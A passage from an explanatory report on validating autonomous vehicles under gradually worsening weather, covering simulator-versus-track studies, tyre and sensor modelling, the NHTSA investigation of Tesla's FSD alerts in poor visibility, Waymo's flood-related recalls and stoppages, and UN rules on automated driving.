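| Depth-sensor system, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The camera network failed on the difficult obstacles whenever it received fully rendered images, even when it was driving the real car, so the rendered images were the likely cause. In the unfamiliar room, the network did better in simulation than in reality, possibly because the simulation left out the room's distracting background.

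These samples are small. A difference of five failures to none, with five runs each, would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but a difference of four to none, with eight runs each, would arise about 8% of the time. Another test supports the second result, though. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in all eight real and all eight simulated runs. The real failures therefore came from errors in detecting obstacles, which did not show up with the simulated sensor.

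The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns. Its braking distance, which matters for a fallback that relies on braking, was only 12% too short, but the car was also travelling about a third slower in that test. With equally strong brakes, it should have stopped in less than half the real car's distance. Its lower speed seems to have nearly offset its weaker braking, so testers should match the approach speed before they compare stopping distances.

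The mixed-reality results are encouraging because the tests produced the same number of failures as real-world driving in every case. A similar method might let testers add simulated fog to a real car's camera images while the car drives and brakes on a real track. Lambertenghi and colleagues added objects rather than weather, so they did not test whether added fog would be equally reliable.

### Does a second simulator help?

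Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, combined two general-purpose simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, hoping each would compensate for the other's errors. They tested lane-keeping networks on generated roads and multiplied the two failure rates for each type of road. A network that failed in 80% of runs in one simulator and 50% in the other would have a combined score of 40%.

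The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone in four of six cases. However, those failures occurred in a digital twin of the small car, which is itself a simulator, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts failures of a physical car.

Multiplying the failure rates from the two simulators removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it can also hide a real danger. A controller that always fails in one simulator and never fails in the other gets a combined score of zero. For a fog ramp, testers could use whichever simulator gives the earlier competence limit until a physical test shows which limit is more accurate.

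*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends rerunning failed tests in a second simulator because some failures occur in only one. A failure that occurs in both is less likely to be caused by a flaw in one simulator, but both can have the same flaw. For example, if neither reduces tyre grip in the rain, both will give braking distances that are far too short.

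### What simulated weather can leave out

There is much less evidence about full-size cars in bad weather. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76 used full-size vehicles, but only three used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray. Only eight reported how often a system passed its tests or had to hand back control.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to choose tests for a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test site. They concluded that simulation can be effective at identifying tests worth running on a track. This is a weaker claim than that simulation can predict the failure rate on the track, but still useful when track time is expensive.

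For weather, testers have to check each sensor separately. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so its light crosses the fog twice. With the same extinction coefficient $\beta$ as before, the strength of a return from distance $d$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-2\beta d}}{d^2}.$$

If simulated fog changes only the camera images, the lidar will work as well as it does in clear air, and a fallback that relies on it may pass a test it should fail. Real fog shortens a lidar's range. A lidar that can just detect an object 200 metres away in clear air would detect the same object only within about 60 metres in fog with a visibility of 196 metres. At the end of the ten-minute fog ramp, where visibility is 49 metres, the range would fall to about 26 metres. These estimates leave out light reflected by the fog itself, which can produce false returns close to the car.

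Engineers can measure a sensor's response at known fog densities in a fog chamber, but the chamber may be shorter than the 75 metres the example car needs to stop, and its artificial droplets may differ in size from natural ones. Road recordings contain natural fog, but they are hard to match in a simulator unless the recording car also carried a visibility meter.

As light fades, a real camera keeps its shutter open for longer and amplifies the signal, which adds blur and noise. At 90 km/h, a car travels 2.5 centimetres during an exposure of a thousandth of a second and 50 centimetres during a fiftieth of a second. A simulator that only darkens the picture leaves out the blur and noise. Sun glare also depends on the lens, because scratches and dirt on it scatter light across the image.

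On real roads, rain also brings reflections, drops on the lens, lower grip and spray from other vehicles. A car that drops back from the lorry ahead gets less spray and a clearer view. A simulator with a single rain setting for the whole scene leaves out this benefit, so it may underrate a cautious controller. Dirt can stay on the lens after the rain stops, so a simulator that leaves it out may overrate a controller in a test that returns to clear weather.

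Winter can change what is in a scene as well as how clearly it appears in an image. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that has to detect people in winter clothes. Removing noise from the image doesn't solve this problem. Testers who add snow to a summer scene would therefore test only part of what changes in winter.

### Why the tyre model affects the alarm

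Some simulators may represent low grip simply as a cap on the braking force. Below that cap, the car responds to gentle braking exactly as it would on a dry road. Real tyres produce braking force by slipping, which means that the wheel turns slightly slower than the car's speed would require. A simple tyre model relates the friction in use, $\mu$, to the slip $s$:

$$\mu(s) = \mu_{\max}\,\frac{2\,s\,s_p}{s^2+s_p^2}$$

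Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the greatest friction available and $s_p$ is the slip at which the tyre reaches it. Friction falls as slip increases beyond $s_p$.

Suppose tyre force peaks at 15% slip on both surfaces and the car brakes gently at 0.5 m/s². With a maximum friction coefficient of 0.7, the wheels slip by about 0.55%. On ice that allows braking of no more than 1 m/s², they slip by 4%. A monitor that compares wheel speed with the car's true speed could detect this difference in a simulator that uses the tyre model, but a simulator that only caps the force would not produce it.

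On a real road, the difference in slip between gentle and hard braking depends on the tyres, the temperature and how accurately the car can measure its own speed. Engineers should therefore measure slip during both kinds of braking on each test surface. A simulator that matches only the total stopping distance could still predict the wrong time for the monitor's alarm.

### Simulators built from recorded drives

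Newer simulators rebuild scenes from recorded drives or generate them with neural networks trained on recordings. Their images can include the texture and sensor noise of real camera footage, so a monitor may be less likely to flag ordinary road images as unfamiliar.

But more realistic images don't always make failures easier to predict. Biagiola and colleagues trained versions of their networks on simulated images that another network had altered to look real. The correlation between the combined failure scores and the digital twin's failures was 0.57 to 0.71 for plain simulated images and 0.42 to 0.46 for the altered ones, depending on the network. The networks trained on altered images drove better, completing an average of 95% of their test roads instead of 69%. This left fewer failures to predict, so the lower correlation doesn't show that realism was harmful.

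A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss one from Waymo, the robotaxi company, that can generate controllable data for several sensors. Such a model could help testers create many versions of a gradual change without designing each scene by hand. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking how simulators based on world models handle new viewpoints and other road users' reactions, and whether their output is consistent over time and between sensors.

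A realistic video can still show impossible driving. A generated video might show the example car stopping from 90 km/h on ice in the distance it needs on a dry road, with every frame looking correct. This mistake could come from the training data, because people tend to slow down on ice, so few recordings would show hard braking from that speed.

Testers can check whether different sensors imply the same weather. Suppose the fog in a generated image has an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre. A lidar return from a reflector 100 metres away should then be about 3% as strong as one from an identical reflector at 50 metres. If it is 25% as strong, as it would be in clear air, the fog affects the image but not the lidar.

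Simulators that rebuild recorded scenes have a further problem with fog. If the original drive took place in clear weather, engineers have to add the fog, and any error in their fog model carries over into the simulated scene. A drive recorded in fog is a poor source for the clear beginning of a ramp, because the recording can't show what the fog hid.

Recordings can still make simulation more useful when engineers pair each real drive with a simulated copy. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses such pairs to estimate real driving performance more precisely. A standard method for this, called a control variate, calculates

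$$\hat\mu = \bar F_n - c\,(\bar G_n - \bar G_k).$$

Here $\bar F_n$ is the average result of $n$ real drives, $\bar G_n$ is the average of their simulated copies and $\bar G_k$ is the average of $k$ additional simulated drives. The constant $c$ sets the size of the correction. If the paired drives were easier than usual in simulation, the formula adjusts the real average to allow for that. With the best choice of $c$, the variance is multiplied by

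$$1-\frac{k}{n+k}\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results.

The *Sim2Val* experiment paired 138 real junction episodes with simulated copies and added 781 simulated episodes. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both driving measures. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula implies that the 138 real episodes combined with the simulated ones would be about as informative as 440 real episodes alone.

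High correlation doesn't mean the simulator is accurate. If it always makes the gap to the next vehicle two metres too large, the correlation is perfect but every gap is wrong. *Sim2Val*'s method can correct such an error because it starts from the real average, but a competence limit taken directly from the simulator would still contain the error. Engineers also need real drives in fog before they can use this method for fog, because the correlation may be much lower in fog than at junctions in good weather.

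### A validation sequence

Testers can move from simulation to the road in stages and decide before each one how much disagreement they will accept.

| Stage | What testers compare | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The same ramps in two simulators | The choice of ramps and monitors for physical tests |
| Component tests | Sensor readings in fog or rain, and braking on slippery surfaces | Use of those sensor and tyre models within the measured range |
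| Test track | Matching simulated and physical ramps | The competence limit, alarm and fallback for the tested car and conditions |
| Passive road logging | The monitor's alarms while a person drives | The false-alarm rate and the threshold in everyday conditions |

Before the track tests, the team should finalize the software and the monitor's threshold, and write down the simulator's predictions and how closely the track results must match them. For example, it might require visibility at the alarm to differ by no more than 15% between the simulator and the track in nine out of ten pairs of runs. Otherwise, the team could decide after seeing the results that almost any difference was acceptable.

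Natural fog won't thicken at a planned rate, so testers can measure how visibility changes on the track and then rerun the simulation with those changes. The first simulation is a prediction, and the rerun shows whether the simulator would have been right given the actual visibility. To limit the danger, testers can use a soft target instead of a lorry and start at a low speed, although the competence limit they measure will then hold only for that speed.

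Testers should compare each simulated run with its matching track run, as well as comparing total failure rates. Suppose a car passes 90 of 100 runs in simulation and 90 of the 100 matching runs on the track. If no run failed in both, the simulator failed to predict all ten track failures even though the totals match. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of simulated passes would fail on the track, testers need 59 simulated passes whose matching track runs all pass too.

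If a simulated result is so close to the limit that the simulator's error could change the outcome, testers should record it as unresolved and repeat the run on the track. Suppose the simulated car stops in 60 metres and the lorry is 70 metres away. If physical tests show that the simulator's stopping distances can be 20% too short, the real car might need 75 metres and hit the lorry.

Passive logging comes next because tunnels, low sun and dirty lorries might trigger false alarms but are rare on a test track. The monitor runs in an ordinary car, but its alarms don't affect the driving. If engineers change the threshold to suit these recordings, they need new recordings to measure the false-alarm rate.

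Engineers can also use the logs to check whether the monitor responds to gradual changes on real roads. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of dangerous fog episodes, they would need 29 such episodes without a miss. They would also need an independent visibility meter to identify the episodes. If they kept only the drives in which the monitor raised an alarm, they would never find the episodes it missed.

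Passive logs can't show whether the fallback works, because the fallback never takes control. They also give only indirect evidence about the competence limit, because the human driver may slow down long before the controller would have failed.

Official methods also limit what engineers can conclude from simulation. According to a 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any claim beyond the tested conditions. Euro NCAP, which publishes car safety ratings, also checks simulated results against physical tests. But its virtual-testing procedure permits idealised perception, in which the simulator gives the driving system accurate information about its surroundings. A car could therefore do well in that procedure without showing that its cameras work in fog.

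Engineers may need to repeat part of the sequence after changing the car. A new camera could alter the monitor's scores and the controller's competence limit but leave the braking measurements valid. New tyres could change the braking distance without affecting a camera-based monitor's scores or the controller's competence limit. If the controller is retrained, engineers need to measure its competence limit again even if the sensors stay the same, because it may fail at a different fog density.

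## What have vehicles on public roads done as conditions worsened?

Crash investigations and recalls can show which step went wrong when conditions worsened on public roads, even though nobody there controls when the worsening starts, measures the fog as it thickens or repeats the drive with the fallback switched off. In the United States, they have revealed late warnings in Tesla cars, a Waymo robotaxi that detected flood water and kept going, and other robotaxis that stopped where they blocked traffic.

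### Tesla: late and missing warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. An alert is therefore useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to act.

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

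On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In 2024 NHTSA suspected that FSD failed to react properly to poor visibility, and by 2026 it had narrowed this suspicion to a failure to detect the poor visibility and warn the driver.

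Tesla calls the monitor that does this its degradation detection system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the new analysis, reports that in the crashes reviewed so far, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

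The summary doesn't give the warning times in seconds, but a last-moment alert can do little to slow a car before a crash. For example, a car travelling at 90 km/h might alert its driver two seconds before it would hit a stopped lorry. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and the car then slows at 5 m/s², it still hits the lorry at about 80 km/h.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced the degradation detection system in a software update. It reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and started work on an improved version of the system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

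That is a weak claim, because an alert can affect a crash without preventing it. It also implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. The nine crashes aren't a random sample, and even if they were, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from 12% to 65%. In March, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and the agency is concerned about both the original and the updated system.

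Tesla has publicly said that FSD can cope with bad visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a reply from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the camera problems caused by glare. Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous.

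These statements matter because a driver who believes FSD works in any weather has less reason to watch for fog. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asked Tesla whether each public claim matches what the system can do.

An engineering analysis is not a finding that a defect exists. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described this one as a current investigation.

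NHTSA's summaries also don't record how quickly visibility fell. Glare can appear almost at once when a driver turns a corner into low sun, whereas fog can thicken for ten minutes. The nine crashes are therefore evidence of late warnings in poor visibility, but they don't show whether a gradual change made the warnings later.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026 could fill some of these gaps. It contains 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August, and Tesla could be fined up to about $139 million for failing to answer fully. For every condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, Tesla has to break down the response to that condition into timed steps at each level of severity. Most of the information NHTSA requested corresponds to something testers would record in a simulator.

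| What NHTSA asks for | Closest measurement in a simulated test |
|---|---|
| Time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it | Main part of the detection delay |
| Time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | Time spent judging whether the change matters |
| Time from detection to the driver alert | Remainder of the detection delay |
| Time from the alert to disengagement | Time the driver has before FSD stops driving |
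| Slowing, braking or steering at or before disengagement | What the fallback does |
| In each crash, time from the last visibility alert to the crash | Lead time, if there was only one alert |
| Greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare | Evidence for the competence limit |
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses | Missed detections and false alarms |

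Timing recognition and the alert separately would help engineers find the fault behind a late warning. Suppose two cars both warn the driver five minutes after fog begins to form. One recognised the fog after a minute but waited another four to alert the driver, while the other took almost five minutes to recognise it. The first car needs a different rule for issuing alerts, and the second needs a better detector.

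The interval between an alert and a crash is harder to interpret, because NHTSA asks for the time since the *last* alert. If a car warned its driver a minute before the crash and again two seconds before, the reported interval would be two seconds, although the driver had a minute's warning. NHTSA also asks how many alerts of each type occurred during the drive, so its engineers should be able to recognise such cases.

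Drivers may also have missed an alert that appears in a log. A Tesla update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Testers who record only the time of the alert in a simulated run would score the two versions the same. If the fallback is a person, they also need to measure when that person responds.

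NHTSA has required Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, and to describe any tradeoffs it observed. The counts before and after each change could show whether Tesla accepted later warnings in return for a smoother ride.

NHTSA's request also covers the severity of conditions in physical terms, such as visibility range or fog density, and a list of conditions the system can't recognise. With those figures, engineers could reproduce the conditions in a test, worsen them gradually, and check whether the alert comes at the same visibility. The request doesn't cover the last moment when the driver could have prevented each crash, but investigators might be able to estimate it from the vehicle logs and video that NHTSA has also requested.

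### Waymo: detecting the water and driving on

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the car has to choose and carry out the safe response itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed".

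In this incident the car detected the danger but tried to cross the water slowly when it should have stopped. An earlier alarm would have helped only if it had triggered a different response.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 of the automated driving systems in its driverless vehicles, though a recall in the United States doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. Waymo owns every car involved and applied an interim remedy to all of them on the day of the incident. It used weather-related limits and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

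This remedy narrows the operational design domain. It works only if the forecast and the map identify the danger beforehand, because it doesn't change what a car does when it meets deep water. Waymo said it was also "working to implement additional software safeguards" (quoted in Transport Topics, 2026). On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

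Soon after the change, another Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta despite the limits, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on* (2026). In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and four Texas cities because of trouble with flooded streets.

### Stopping in a harmful place

On 18 November 2026, a storm brought 58.7 millimetres of rain to downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, as saying that at least five Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets. One blocked traffic at Oak and Cole Streets by occupying the lane with the least water. Another stopped in a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around it.

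It is unclear why each car stopped. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes a car on Bayshore Boulevard as disabled, while Engadget wrote that the cars seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If a car detected the water and stopped, its monitor worked but its fallback caused the obstruction, so it would need a better place to stop. If water disabled the car, it had already gone too far and would have needed an earlier alarm.

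One Waymo passenger told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that her car stopped at a flooded junction and that the company's staff tried for half an hour before they could move it remotely to the right-hand lane. A simulated test in which a remote operator always solves the problem within seconds would make remote help look much better than it was in this case.

The cars had caused similar trouble without any bad weather. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) recounts that a power cut in December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Bryant Walker Smith had already called the definition of a minimal risk condition circular, and he took these stoppages as further evidence. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argued that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet before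 it counts as a minimal risk condition. He also wrote that he didn't know what Waymo's system does while it waits for remote assistance.

A floor would also matter for testing. Without one, testers could record the car at Oak and Cole as having reached its minimal risk condition because it was stopped and stable, even though it was blocking traffic.

### Withdrawing the fleet on a forecast

Five days after the San Francisco floods, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because forecasters expected heavy rain and flooding. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Waymo had done the same on 25 December 2025, after a flash-flood warning, Futurism reported.

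The contrast with 18 November shows how much the timing of a shutdown matters. A Waymo spokesman said the company had followed that day's storm for hours and cut the number of cars in service beforehand. But Waymo didn't stop the whole service until about 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking flooded streets.

A forecast can give hours of warning, far more than any monitor in a car, and a parked robotaxi can't block a junction. But the pause depends on company staff and meteorologists, so it doesn't show whether the car would have noticed the water. It also works only for dangers that someone can predict over a wide area. The car would still have to deal with a burst water main or a sudden patch of fog itself.

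Withdrawing the fleet also prevents far more driving than a single needless stop does. On 18 November the suspension affected every rider in the area, including those on streets that stayed dry. A company can accept this loss of service for a rare storm, but not for weather that lasts all winter. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026, and two months later it was still testing its cars in snow.

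It makes sense for a simulated test to treat the forecast as a separate layer with its own false alarms and misses. Testers could first score the decision to send the car out, then start the drive in rising water anyway to see how the car behaves after a missed forecast. A test that includes only weather in which the company would let the car operate can't show this.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. The system must ask the driver to take over when it detects an unplanned event, which includes bad weather. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must bring the car to a standstill using a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Manufacturers also need a strategy, such as slowing down or handing back control, for conditions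 that shorten the sensors' range.

The ten-second countdown starts when the system asks the driver to take over. In a ten-minute fog ramp, a system that took nine minutes to detect the fog would still give the driver ten seconds, but visibility would be down to about 66 metres, and a car at 90 km/h covers 250 metres in that time. The rule on sensor range is meant to prevent this, and a gradual-degradation test could show whether a manufacturer's strategy works.

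Regulation 157 doesn't cover FSD, which the driver has to supervise constantly, or robotaxis, which have no driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance and has been in force since 22 September 2024. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

Broader UN rules on automated driving are not yet in force. In June 2026, countries voted to adopt matching rules under two international agreements. Regulation 185 belongs to the older agreement, which the United States, Canada and China haven't joined. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. An official who worked on the rules told the news agency AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving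 cars*.

The new rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported. Manufacturers have to provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. But the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on a company's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after launch, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore include a test with gradually thickening fog in its safety case, but would have to justify how fast the fog thickens and what counts as passing.

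The rules use the term *mitigated* risk condition instead of minimal risk condition. Draft guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state must be. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. A car in a flooded crosswalk can meet this description, so the question Smith raised remains open.

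Such a stop might not appear in official reports. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that the draft required manufacturers to report certain failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not cases in which the car reached it in an unsafe place. Negotiators were still editing the draft then. If the final version keeps this gap, regulators could receive no report of a car that stopped as designed but blocked an ambulance.

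In the United States, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency announced in July 2026 that it would update the guidance. In the Tesla and Waymo cases, NHTSA relied instead on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls, which it has used after something has gone wrong.

### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate, because they show neither how many times the system failed nor how many times it could have failed. If owners drove a million miles in poor visibility with FSD engaged, nine crashes would mean one every 111,000 miles, compared with one every 11 million if they drove 100 million such miles.

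Tesla's reply to NHTSA may not show how often FSD crashes per mile in poor visibility, because the agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in fog, dust or glare. Dividing the crashes by all FSD miles would not give that rate, since the total includes a great deal of driving in clear weather.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related. It can also take time to establish whether FSD was active in a crash. After a Tesla hit a police car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not independently confirmed that it was active.

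The definition of a relevant crash also affects the count. NHTSA's request includes crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. If a driver notices thick fog and takes over, a crash ten seconds after the takeover is counted, but not one 20 seconds after.

Crash reports also leave out most outcomes a test would record. If a driver sees fog and takes over before the car gives any warning, the monitor has failed but there is no crash to report. A false alarm on a clear day usually causes no crash either. The reports can show that late warnings happen, but not how often the monitor warns in time or how many needless alerts it gives.

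The Waymo figures have the same weakness. The mayor's count of at least five stalled cars comes without figures for how many robotaxis were on the road that morning, how many reached flooded streets, or how many turned around safely. Waymo had also reduced its fleet, so a comparison with an earlier storm would have to account for that.

Taking cars off the road can make the record look better even if the software hasn't improved. If Waymo parks its cars during every forecast storm, fewer will stall in floods, but those that meet unexpected water may behave as before. To estimate how well the cars themselves respond, engineers would need to know how many met deep water while in service and what each one did.
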